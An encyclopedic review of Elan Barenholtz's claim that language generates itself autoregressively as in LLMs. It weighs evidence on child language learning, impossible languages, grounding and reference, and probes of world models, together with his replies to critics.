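# Criticisms of Elan Barenholtz's autoregressive theory of language and his replies

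## Barenholtz's claim and the three steps of his argument

Elan Barenholtz, a cognitive scientist at Florida Atlantic University, argues that large language models (LLMs) show how human language works. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, which are neural networks first trained to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. Barenholtz holds that language continues itself from its own statistical structure, in people as in machines. If he is right, a child needs no inborn grammar to learn language, words do not work by standing for things, and a speaker can talk without consulting an internal model of the world. He therefore disagrees with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that part of grammar is innate, and with a long tradition in philosophy that explains meaning by reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for.

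Barenholtz came to this view from the study of vision, not from linguistics. According to his biography at the Machine Perception and Cognitive Robotics Laboratory, which he co-founded, he took his doctorate in experimental psychology and cognitive science at Rutgers University and began by studying visual perception and object recognition. He explains how his thinking changed in *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, an undated podcast conversation with the biologist Michael Levin. His training was broadly Bayesian, meaning that he learned to treat the mind as inferring what is true of the outside world from incomplete evidence. Around 2013 or 2014, neural networks that could label images began to draw him away from that work. Image generators impressed him next, because their output seemed to reflect the subtext and humour in a written request. He had what he calls his epiphany when he saw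 that LLMs produced language by only ever generating the next piece of text. He concluded that language does not need the inference about an external world that his field had taught him to build theories on.

### Continuing a text, one token at a time

A token is the unit of text that an LLM reads and produces, a word or part of a word. Suppose the text so far is "Grab the red book on the". The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.6 for "shelf", 0.2 for "table" and almost nothing for "oxygen" (the figures are invented). The program draws one token according to these probabilities, say "shelf", adds it to the text and runs the network again on "Grab the red book on the shelf", where a full stop or "and" might now be likely. Autoregression is the name for this procedure: producing a sequence one unit at a time, each new unit computed from those before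 it and then added to the input. In symbols, the probability of a whole text of n tokens is

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". During training the network runs over text that people have already written, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability next time.

Before the network can compute anything, it has to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the token in relation to all the others. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), an essay for the magazine iai News, Barenholtz describes an embedding as an address in a space of many dimensions. The model has never seen anything red, but it has a position for "red" relative to "orange", "blood", "firetruck" and "stop". "There is no content at the address," he writes; the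 position consists only of relations.

The picture of one address per word fits static word embeddings, an older technology, better than it fits an LLM. A static embedding gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a corpus, the body of text from which a model learns. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) gives the example of "sharp", which has the same static embedding in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". An LLM also starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, but its later layers recompute that list based on the surrounding words, so the two uses of "sharp" end up with different numbers.

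Barenholtz's own term is autogeneration. It names a property of data: the data's internal structure is enough to generate more data of the same kind. The distinction from autoregression matters to him, and he draws it most plainly in the abstract of a talk at the Wolfram Institute, where autogeneration is a static property of a system and autoregression a process that unfolds in time. A corpus is finite, yet a model that has learned its structure can go on producing new and coherent sentences without end. He adds a condition. A Markov model, in his sense one that looks only at a short fixed stretch of preceding text, cannot exploit the property, because the structure spans long distances. (An LLM also has a maximum length of input, so the contrast is really between short and very long stretches.)

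He attributes almost all of this to the data and very little to the network. In conversation with Levin, he compared transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, to jello, which takes the shape of whatever mould it fills.

### From a property of text to a theory of speakers

Barenholtz made the boldest version of his argument in a post on X on 11 November 2025, which drew about 66,000 views and 189 replies. He sorts all structured sequences into three kinds. External rules generate the first kind, such as chess moves and the Fibonacci numbers. External processes, such as DNA replication, the weather and the stock market, generate the second. The third kind is self-contained, and its only rule is to continue according to its own structure. He writes that language is the only known sequence of this third kind that does anything.

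Barenholtz draws three conclusions. The first is that language requires no innate or external grammar and no world model, because the corpus already contains its own generative structure. He therefore concludes that "Chomsky was wrong." The second is that language is the only self-contained system with coherent, functional output. The third is that people must generate language the same way LLMs do, because it would be absurd to suppose that people follow an external system of rules that the models merely happen to duplicate.

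The sorting is less secure than the post suggests. Barenholtz himself cites work in which researchers trained networks only on records of chess or Othello moves, and the networks learned to continue a game. Yet by his own account chess has external rules. Success at continuing a sequence therefore does not show whether the sequence is self-contained or follows external rules that the network has learned, wholly or in part, from their effects. The post does not address this difficulty. Barenholtz comes closest to answering it when he tells Levin that transformers he trained on Fibonacci and similar sequences failed badly. He takes this as strong evidence that transformers cannot devise a scheme of their own when the data lack the right structure. But he gives Levin no figures, and failure on fast-growing numbers is weak evidence about external rules in general, since networks have no such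 trouble with chess moves.

He has also wavered on whether language is unique. In the post he treats it as unique, but in the Wolfram Institute abstract he finds the same architecture in short-term memory, gene regulation and the immune system. His argument about human speech does not depend on language being unique.

Six months after the post, he opened the iai essay with a thought experiment. Archaeologists unearth clay tablets covered in squiggles from a lost civilisation, and they have no bilingual text or descendant language. Someone then produces an algorithm that correctly derives the right side of each tablet from the left. Barenholtz writes that this would be an extraordinary discovery, and that people would still ask what the symbols mean. He then replaces the tablets with the internet and the algorithm with an LLM, which learns to talk even though our words are as arbitrary to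 it as the squiggles are to the archaeologists.

Put together, the post, the essay and the conversation yield an argument in three steps:

1. A system trained only to continue text acquires language. The corpus therefore holds what a learner needs, and no innate grammar is necessary.
2. What the system learns lies in relations among words. Language therefore needs neither reference nor a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things in the world are arranged and behave, as distinct from how words are used.
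3. It would be an absurd coincidence if people used another mechanism and ended up with the same language. They therefore generate it the same way.

The steps can fail separately. In step 1, Barenholtz challenges the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children's input is too limited to determine the grammar they acquire. He reasons from what is enough for a machine to what a child can do without. His premise holds most clearly for a model that has had only its first training on text, because companies then train their chatbots on people's examples and ratings before releasing them.

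Step 2 does not follow just from the fact that a model receives only text, because a system could in principle build a model of the world from text. In the November post, Barenholtz rules out a world model as unnecessary. In his 2026 paper he is more careful, and says that his results do not entitle him to claim that language models lack internal models of the world. He offers coordination in place of reference. In a second post, dated 13 November 2025, he suggests that the words "grab that red book on the shelf" set off looking, walking and mental images in the same way that they set off further words. When this works reliably, people describe the words as referring to the book.

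Barenholtz's claims about human beings depend on step 3, which is an inference to the best explanation. In one version, given in the comments under one of his newsletter essays, he argues that if people produced language by some other means, such as syntax or grounding (the connection of words to perception, action or things in the world), the fact that text contains enough structure to generate itself would be "unaccounted for" and extremely surprising. He also told Levin that people made language, so their brains must already have had the capacity for this sort of structure.

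### What he qualifies, and what he leaves strong

Barenholtz writes in the iai essay that the brain "may exploit" the predictive structure already present in language, but he does not say that the brain is a transformer. "It's not that the brain is literally an LLM," he writes in the same passage, which Bishop and Cowley (2026) quote in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* He also told Levin that he does not think the brain splits speech into tokens as the models do. When a reader of the newsletter asked whether the human token would be a phoneme, a word or something else, he answered that he did not know. He thought the detail might be somewhat arbitrary, as long as the brain represents discrete symbols and their statistics. Elsewhere in the same comments he is less guarded, and contends that "human language is also an LLM", existing alongside an animal intelligence that feels.

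Barenholtz accepts that perception can start and steer speech. In his conversation with Levin, he explains that if he sees Levin and says so, vision has supplied something to language, much as an image can be part of the input to a multimodal model. In his post of 13 November, a person sees two red books and asks "which one do you want?" The sight prompts the sentence as a user prompts an LLM, and autoregression alone then produces the words. But he denies that perception takes any part in computing the next word, which makes his view distinctive, since hardly anyone doubts that people talk about what they see.

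His last qualification separates autogeneration from any particular way of using it. A diffusion model generates many tokens at once and refines them together over several passes, instead of adding them one by one. He says such a model would demonstrate autogeneration just as well, because it would still draw on the internal structure of language. He nonetheless thinks that people are autoregressive, producing each word from the words before it. His concession about diffusion models weakens step 3, because if two quite different procedures can exploit the same structure, one cannot tell from the structure alone which of them people use, or whether they use either.

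There are two claims here. The weak one is that text has this structure, meaning that a learner with only a corpus can extract enough from it to continue it coherently. Barenholtz calls this "incontrovertible", and LLMs bear it out. The claim is about what networks can learn and isn't true by definition. The formula given earlier, which breaks the probability of a text into a chain of next-token probabilities, holds for any sequence, including chess games and weather records, so it reveals nothing special about language. But nobody could have known in advance that a network could estimate those probabilities from a finite sample well enough to hold a conversation.

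The strong claim is that people produce speech from this structure, so that once the prompt is in, a person's next word comes only from the statistics of the previous words. The fluency of LLMs cannot establish this. LLMs are trained on what people have said and written, so we would expect their output to resemble human language to some extent however people produce sentences. Barenholtz is more confident in the strong claim in some venues than in others. On X he writes that the success of LLMs "forces the conclusion", while in the iai essay he writes that the brain "may" exploit the structure. In the newsletter comments he accepts that it is up to him to show that people and models are equivalent, and he points to evidence from human behaviour to support this.

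Few specialists have answered Barenholtz by name. Bishop, an emeritus professor at Goldsmiths, and Cowley, an emeritus professor at the University of Southern Denmark, have done so, but they mostly want to build on his theory. He set out the theory largely in Substack essays published from June 2025 to February 2026, and much of the exchange takes place in the comments on them, where readers object and he often replies. The iai essay also has two long comments, one by Bishop and one by a reader named Phillip Hart, with no visible answer from him. The more technical objections come from linguists and machine-learning researchers who were responding to other people's claims about LLMs. Their arguments apply to his steps to the extent that he makes the same claims.

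## Whether language models show how children learn language

In step 1 of his argument, Barenholtz denies that a child needs an inborn grammar. The opposing argument, called the poverty of the stimulus, is easiest to understand with one sentence pattern as an example.

### Two rules that fit the same sentences

English speakers accept "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" but reject "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon". In the first sentence, "who" goes with two gaps, one after "met" and one after "annoy", where a person's name would otherwise go. In the second, "you" fills the later gap. Linguists call this pattern across-the-board movement. When "and" joins two phrases and "who" has a gap in one of them, it needs a gap in the other as well.

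Suppose a child is choosing between two rules. The loose rule requires at least one gap somewhere after "who". The strict rule adds that when two phrases are joined, both must have a gap. "I know who you talked with yesterday" fits both rules, and so does every other correct sentence, because the strict rule allows nothing that the loose rule forbids. The child could reject the loose rule after learning that a sentence only it allows is wrong, but parents do not explain such things. English speakers end up with the strict rule anyway.

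Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the general argument in numbered premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. A learner has to find the right rule among many candidates.
2. The input is finite and noisy, and it fits several of the candidates.
3. Children reliably find the right rule all the same.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do so from that input.
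5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to it.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Every learner that generalises has one. Premise 5 is the narrower claim that some of the child's biases are specific to language.

One reply to premise 4 is based on next-token prediction. If the loose rule were right, sentences like the bad one would turn up now and then, and a learner that tracks frequencies can treat their continued absence as evidence for the strict rule. But this works only after the learner has met many sentences in which the bad pattern could have appeared, so it depends heavily on the amount of input.

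### How much more text a model gets

American children hear around 30,000 words a day, or about 11 million a year, according to the estimate used in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024). At that rate, a child has heard about 110 million words by the age of ten. Current LLMs are trained on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Each trillion words is roughly 9,000 times what a ten-year-old has heard, or about 90,000 years of a child's input.

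Estimates of children's language input collected by Yang and colleagues range from 6 to 60 million words by the age of five. Doubling the highest estimate to cover ten years gives 120 million words, so a model trained on a trillion words would still receive more than 8,000 times as many.

LLMs show that a network can extract grammar from an enormous amount of text, but Step 1 requires this to be possible from the much smaller amount of language a child encounters.

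### Networks on a child's share of words

Lan and colleagues tested across-the-board movement directly. They were responding to a paper by Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, not to Barenholtz. That paper had concluded that networks learn how English uses words like "who" well enough to defeat the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for that part of grammar. The seven networks Lan and colleagues tested are now outdated, and the strongest was GPT-3. Two were trained on transcripts of talk with children, equal to about ten months of a child's input, and two on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, equal to about eight years.

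The researchers generated 6,624 sets of sentences from templates. A network succeeded on a set if it gave the right continuation ("soon") a higher probability than the wrong one ("you"), by any margin. GPT-3, which was trained on the equivalent of about 10,300 years of input, succeeded in 71.6% of cases. No other network got above 30.1%.

A network might favour "you" just because it is a common word, so the researchers also checked whether each network favoured "soon" more strongly after "who" than after "that", which allows no gap. On this easier measure, a Wikipedia-trained transformer scored 56.7%. When they added 200 template sentences containing constructions that the Wikipedia text lacked and retrained the network, its score rose to 97.2%. On a related construction, the parasitic gap ("I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon"), its score rose from 14.4% to 65.5%. Lan and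 colleagues tentatively conclude that the network could learn the patterns, but that the original text did not contain enough evidence for it to do so.

The gain is weaker evidence than it looks from those figures. On the plain comparison of "soon" with "you", the retrained network still scored only 35.8% for across-the-board movement, up from 13.7%. The added sentences opened with the same words as the test sentences. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a network could also pass the easier measure by linking "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you" anywhere in a sentence. They also retrained the network only once.

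Yang and colleagues give step 1 more support. They trained networks on 10 to 100 million words. In the training sets of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They tested four kinds of knowledge that children mostly acquire between the ages of three and six: which verb moves to the front of a yes-no question, which parts of a sentence a question word cannot come from (linguists call these islands), whom "herself" can refer to, and when "want to" can shrink to "wanna". They removed every sentence that directly showed the right rule from some of the training text. For networks trained on that filtered text, the table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. The five-word model is a much simpler program that predicts each word from the four before it.

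| | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Five-word model, 10 million words | Five-word model, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 58.3 | 61.4 |
| Yes-no questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| "Herself" | 52.8 | 65.1 | 45.3 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 77.4 | 74.6 |

Yang and colleagues take the transformer's scores as evidence against the claim that these rules can only come from innate syntax. The five-word model's scores are a reason for caution, because it cannot represent a rule about phrases nested inside phrases, yet it beat the transformer on questions and nearly matched it on "wanna" at 10 million words. The transformer's scores on islands and "herself" are better evidence, because the simpler model scored much lower there. The transformer did not improve on questions with more text, and scored 51.9% after 100 million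 words. GPT-5.4, a recent LLM, scored over 90% on every part of the same test. So LLMs can master these patterns, but nobody has shown that a network can do so from the number of words a child hears.

The largest effort to close the gap is the BabyLM challenge, a competition held since 2023 in which teams train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Its usual grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, and individual people choose the correct one nearly 90% of the time. In the review by Bazin and colleagues, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. That model, GPT-BERT, learns partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. The best purely autoregressive model, a GPT-2, reached only 75% after 100 million words, which matters because Barenholtz's theory is built on autoregression.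 The networks also go over their text three to ten times in the studies reviewed, whereas a child hears a sentence once.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison more favorable to small models, some of which do about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese to the previously English-only contest.

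Bazin and colleagues conclude that this research has neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus nor shown that language-specific biases are necessary. They have in mind researchers such as Piantadosi (2024), who argues that language models undermine strong claims for innateness. His position is close to Barenholtz's "Chomsky was wrong", so the replies to him are also relevant to Barenholtz. Katzir replied in 2023, when Piantadosi's chapter was already circulating, and Kodner, Payne and Heinz also wrote a reply. Lan and colleagues cite both replies to support their view that current LLMs are not plausible models of human linguistic cognition. Barenholtz does not appear to have answered either reply or the BabyLM results.

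### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky and others raise another objection, which would still apply if models needed less data. As far as linguists know, no human language has a rule that depends on counting words, such as one that puts a marker three words after every verb. If a network learns "impossible" languages with such rules as easily as real ones, it lacks whatever keeps people from using them. Its success with English would then be little evidence of how a child narrows down the possible rules of a language.

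In 2024 Kallini and colleagues reported that GPT-2 learned English more easily than scrambled or reversed versions of it. Later results are mixed. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the test to more languages and found that GPT-2 usually did better on a real language than on its altered versions, although real languages as a group were not easier than impossible ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. In seven of the nine languages, the real version was no easier than one with the first and third words of every sentence swapped. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), by contrast, a small GPT-2 ended with a prediction error of 0.83 on natural language, against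 1.63 and 1.81 on two impossible variants.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in set-up. Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from Kallini's team and used other training settings, and they admit that such choices could affect the result. Researchers also dispute what a difference in difficulty would mean. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, take the Kallini result to show a similarity between models and infants. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that the hard languages were simply more complex or more random, and that GPT-2 learned several of the others almost as easily as English. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) defends the method as a way to uncover human biases,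 while noting that many models have effectively perfect memory for long stretches of words. The experiments described here all used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a current LLM might behave differently.

None of these papers is aimed at Barenholtz, and he does not appear to have discussed them, but they raise a problem for his theory. He compared transformers to jello that takes the shape of any mould, and a learner that flexible cannot explain why human languages share the limits they do. He could answer that human brains shaped the languages, since he told Levin that brains must already have had the capacity for this kind of structure. But Chomsky could agree with that. Inborn biases may have shaped every human language, in which case a corpus reflects those biases and a model that learns from it benefits from them without having them itself.

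### His replies about data

In the comments on Barenholtz's newsletter essay "You're an LLM, deal with it", a reader quoted the psychologist Keith Holyoak, who writes that LLMs receive orders of magnitude more training data than a person does. Barenholtz accepted that the gap is real but replied that current training is crude, because developers train the biggest model they can build on as much data as they can. Children, he wrote, get a different curriculum, with multimodal data in a suitable behavioural setting, and a better curriculum might dramatically reduce the amount of data an LLM needs. He added that "how you get to the trained parameters may be besides the point".

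The second point may protect step 3, which concerns how adults produce speech, because two systems could come to generate sentences the same way after learning differently. But "Chomsky was wrong" is a claim about how children learn language. A child with an inborn grammar and a network trained on a trillion words might end up generating sentences the same way, and this similarity would not show that the child learned without an inborn grammar. If how a system learns is irrelevant, LLMs give Barenholtz no argument against innateness.

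Another reader objected that next-token prediction plays no part in learning a language, because learners are busy working out what the other person means. Barenholtz replied that people probably do learn by prediction and feedback. He wrote that they hear "large volumes" of speech unfold word by word and keep track of its statistics. This describes a possible way of learning, but it leaves open whether children hear enough speech for it to work.

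The same difficulty affects his account of grammar. The subtitle of his essay "Syntax is Dead! Long Live Syntax!" (8 August 2025) describes grammar as "an emergent property of generative language". LLMs follow grammatical rules that nobody wrote into them, so grammar can emerge in this sense. The small-scale experiments have not yet shown whether it would emerge from a few tens of millions of words in a learner with no bias towards grammar.

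His point about the curriculum is a prediction, and the BabyLM teams have tried rough versions of it. Charpentier and colleagues report that ordering the training material was again the most popular approach in 2025, but again not among the most effective. Only one team entered a model that learned from images as well as text, and it scored below the organisers' baselines, though the organisers suspect that the rules of that track hold models back. Other entries used a larger model to give feedback on the small model's output. One of these slightly beat its baseline, but the organisers say the approach is not yet as effective as plain training on text. Captioned pictures and an artificial tutor are very different from a child's life at home, so these results neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

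It is also in tension with step 2, which holds that what a speaker learns lies in relations among words. Sights, actions and the company of adults might only help a child learn faster, by directing attention to the right words at the right moment. Step 2 could still be true in that case, because what the child learns would still consist of relations among words. Or they might supply information that the words a child hears do not contain, for instance by showing who did what to whom and so which noun is the subject. Those words would then not be enough on their own, and step 1 would fail for children even if it holds for machines. Barenholtz does not say which he means. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children acquire language, so sight cannot be essential, though blind children still have touch, sound and people who respond to them.

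## Whether words can work without reference to the world

A child who looks at a fire engine while an adult says "red" has an experience that a text cannot supply. Step 2 of Barenholtz's argument implies that language doesn't require such experience, because everything a speaker needs to talk lies in relations among words. Barenholtz tends to reject reference, grounding and the need for a body together, but an argument against one may not apply to the others.

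### What "red" needs

For the word "red", reference is its relation to the colour, and grounding might be the habit of saying "red" when seeing ripe tomatoes. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts. People usually get grounding this way, but perhaps it is not the only way.

A person can have a body and refer to a colour without ever having seen it. When a woman blind from birth says that ripe tomatoes are red, she is talking about the same colour as everyone else, and she is right. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott discusses such people as a test of "strong embodiment", the view that understanding "that car is red" takes a mental re-creation of the sight of red. In *Vector Grounding?*, an online exchange with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, an anonymous correspondent suggests that LLMs are in a similar position, grounded indirectly through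 the experience of the people whose words they learn from.

Harnad agrees that words can ground other words in this way, but an argument he made in 1990 suggests a limit. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown characters. The blind woman avoids this problem because she has touched tomatoes and heard cars, which gives her a starting point that a model trained only on text lacks.

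In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that reference is the one central to this puzzle. They conclude that neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for reference. In their view, some text-only LLMs may have it, particularly those further trained on people's ratings, because these models stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world. They add that having reference would not amount to understanding.

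If they are right, Barenholtz infers too much from the fact that an LLM has no senses. He said on the podcast Thoughtforms Life that language cannot have reference, because next-word generation leaves no room for another mechanism. But reference need not be a mechanism that operates while someone speaks. People refer to Aristotle through a chain of earlier speakers that goes back to him, whatever happens in their heads as they say the name. Speakers could belong to such a chain and still produce each word autoregressively.

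Barenholtz's comparison of sight to an image in a model's prompt is harder to defend. A multimodal model converts the picture into numbers of the same kind as its word embeddings, and language then continues "on its own logic". But a person who sees a red book will say "red" only if a similar conversion reliably links the sight of red with the word, and that link is a form of grounding. Barenholtz places it at the input to the language system instead of in the word's meaning, but speakers still depend on it.

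The same thing happens when a listener acts on a sentence. As Bishop and Cowley summarise Barenholtz's view, language sets up conditions that generate imagery, and the listener compares the imagery with what she perceives, then acts. The comparison can help her only if "red" calls up the right sort of image.

Text does teach a good deal about colour. *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (Savchuk, 2025) reports a study in which Douglas Guilbeault of Stanford and his colleagues asked more than 500 men with normal vision, more than 150 colourblind men and GPT-3.5, an LLM trained only on text, to match colours to words. Some words, such as "grass", had obvious colours, but others were abstract or invented. Guilbeault explains in AIhub's *Statistical or embodied* (2026) that a model could be expected to learn familiar pairings, such as red for anger, from text alone. GPT-3.5 also consistently matched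 colours to words with no standard colour, and like the men it linked "math" with blue.

The two groups of men nevertheless gave answers closer to each other's than to GPT-3.5's. When asked which colour was least like "math", people most often chose pink, while GPT-3.5 most often chose purple. Guilbeault concludes that a model can learn a surprising amount about colour from text, but that perception matters too. The evidence that perception matters is limited, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and most colourblind people still see many colours. The study had no human group that knew colour only through words.

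### The people who wrote the text

Phillip Hart, a reader of the iai essay, put a different objection to Barenholtz in a comment dated 23 May 2026. Hart accepts that language can continue itself but thinks it gains this ability late. In his account, a child first hears caregivers use "mummy" and "daddy" for particular people and starts to use the words the same way. The child then notices that these words often come with action words such as "go" or "run", and so learns word order. Only after that can the child's language begin to generate more of itself. Hart says an LLM learns the finished structure without the meanings that people built it to express, and he calls the result "a linguistic zombie". Barenholtz has not visibly replied.

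Hart offers no data for this order of events. Blind children learn colour words, so children can learn some words without perceiving what they refer to, but Hart could still be right about a child's first words. His point about origins is harder to dismiss. "Red" appears near "firetruck" in English text partly because people saw red firetrucks and wrote about them.

In a Substack note of 5 June 2026, Barenholtz accepts a similar point about video. He writes that video-generating models show objects falling and colliding because physics had already shaped the footage they learned from, and that they need only the "fingerprints" that the world's constraints leave on data. The same argument about language is a fair answer to Hart about machines, since an LLM can use the traces of what people saw without seeing anything itself. It does not explain how children learn, because they encounter both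 words and the things the words refer to. It is also hard to reconcile with his November 2025 claim that language is self-contained, unlike sequences that external processes generate, because if the world shaped language, an external process helped to generate it.

Bishop and Cowley raise a related problem, although their paper is mainly sympathetic. They use Barenholtz's theory to supplement the work of Roy Harris, an Oxford linguist who denied that words are fixed labels for things. Harris held that language is something people do in a particular situation, using signs to coordinate what they will do next. Bishop and Cowley think Barenholtz can explain why signs prompt a continuation, which Harris left unexplained. But they hold that LLMs expose the structure of an archive, the traces of past speech and writing, which they distinguish from language itself. Their example is the clay tablets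 in Barenholtz's essay. An algorithm could predict the symbols perfectly without showing the archaeologists what the writers meant.

This disagreement is partly about what "language" means. If it means a live activity between people, no corpus is language, but Barenholtz can reply that he is describing the structure people draw on when they talk. A more serious objection, which the paper takes from Cowley's earlier work, is that people can be "specifically and appropriately right", whereas a continuation of the archive merely fits. "That book is red" may fit a conversation equally well whether the book is red or blue, but it is true only if the book is red.

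Barenholtz can explain why speakers usually call a red book "red", since seeing the book acts as a prompt that makes the word more likely. He has more difficulty explaining what makes the word correct. He replaces reference with coordination, so a sentence about the book works if the listener picks up the intended one. Suppose two people under a red lamp both call a white book red, and one hands it to the other. They have coordinated but are wrong about the book's colour. He could say that their coordination will fail later, in daylight, but it will fail because the book is white.

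Bishop and Cowley go further, claiming that no process driven by an archive can be answerable to the world in the way people are. They do not test this claim, and they leave a fuller account of human judgement to later work. Barenholtz does not appear to have answered the paper.

### Inventing new symbols

A reader commenting on Barenholtz's essay "You're an LLM, deal with it" asked how a self-contained system of words could produce complex numbers, tensor calculus or Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to calculate how particles interact. None of these existed in any corpus before somebody invented them. The reader argues that symbols depend on perception and action. When something in the world does not fit the existing symbols, people experiment and use the results to build new ones. In the reader's view, an LLM without a body gets no such correction and can only rearrange the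 symbols it has. No reply from Barenholtz appears under the comment.

Results in mathematics count against the last part of this objection. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. An LLM writes short programs, another program runs and scores them, and the LLM then tries to improve on the best. FunSearch was applied to cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid, no three of which lie on a line. It found a cap set in eight dimensions larger than any known before, so the result was not in any corpus. But mathematicians had already defined cap sets, so the case shows an LLM contributing to a discovery within an existing system of symbols. It doesn't show that an LLM can invent a new system, as mathematicians did with complex numbers.

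The scores complicate the comparison, because they gave the LLM feedback from outside its corpus. Training can supply such feedback too. A lecture slide from the Ginsburg Lab at Kyoto University describes how developers first train a model on text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to raise a model's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reward depends on whether an answer is correct, which is information from outside the text. Discoveries by a model trained this way therefore do not necessarily show what continuing a corpus can achieve alone.

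This partly supports the reader's argument, because correction from outside the corpus does seem to help. At least in mathematics, however, that correction does not require a body, because a program can check an answer. But Feynman diagrams had to agree with measurements of real particles, so success in pure mathematics is weak evidence about that kind of invention.

### Maps inside language models

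Some researchers would reject step 2 on different grounds, because they think LLMs do build models of the world from text. The best-known evidence is in Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which was published before Barenholtz's theory. They used a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a property from a model's internal activity.

They gave Llama-2, a family of LLMs from Meta, the names of 39,585 places and recorded the internal activity at the last token of each name. They then fitted a formula that turned this activity into latitude and longitude for some of the places, and tested it on the rest. The formula was linear, meaning that it only multiplied the recorded numbers by fixed weights and added them up. They scored it with R², defined as

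R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average location scores 0. The probe reached 0.88 on the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.91 on the one with 70 billion. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that LLMs have "basic ingredients of a world model".

The researchers also note that a model might record only which country a place is in, while the probe learns from its training examples where each country lies. The map would then be in the probe rather than in the model. To test this, they trained probes with one whole country left out at a time. On an error scale where chance gives 0.5, the error for the smaller model rose from 0.071 to 0.170. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. The researchers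 call this weak evidence that the model itself had learned geography.

In *Muddles about models*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replies that a correlation with location is not a map. He quotes the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who noticed that the probe had placed several North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis doubted that the LLM would use those positions if asked for a distance. Marcus agrees with Barenholtz that LLMs lack proper world models but draws the opposite lesson. He writes in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that this lack causes much of what is wrong with LLMs.

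Barenholtz responded in his paper "World Properties without World Models". He used the same places and the same training and test sets, but replaced the LLM's activity with static word embeddings. He represented each place by averaging the embeddings of the words in its name, so no network processed the name. With three different sets of embeddings, the probe scored between 0.50 and 0.59. In the best case, word associations alone therefore accounted for over half of the variation in location. For example, British spellings such as "organising" are closer to the names of eastern places, and words such as "ucla" are closer to the names of western ones.

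He then asked what accounted for the LLM's higher score. A predictor given only a place's country, which always predicts the average location of that country's places, scores about 0.96. So a score of 0.88 does not require information about where places lie within their countries.

Averaged word embeddings cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore tried entity vectors, which are static embeddings of individual places, derived from each place's Wikipedia article and the links around it. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. GloVe is one of his three sets of word embeddings, and Pythia is another LLM. The third column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions within countries, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

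| | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz concludes that successful probing alone cannot distinguish a model of the world from a record of word associations. His results support this, and he reports a similar pattern for historical figures' death dates, sentences about pain and emotions in stories. But the comparison with entity vectors makes the associations look somewhat better than they are. They match Pythia on R², but their median error is about twice as large. They also have an advantage, as he acknowledges, because he specifies which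 place is meant, whereas an LLM has to work it out from the name.

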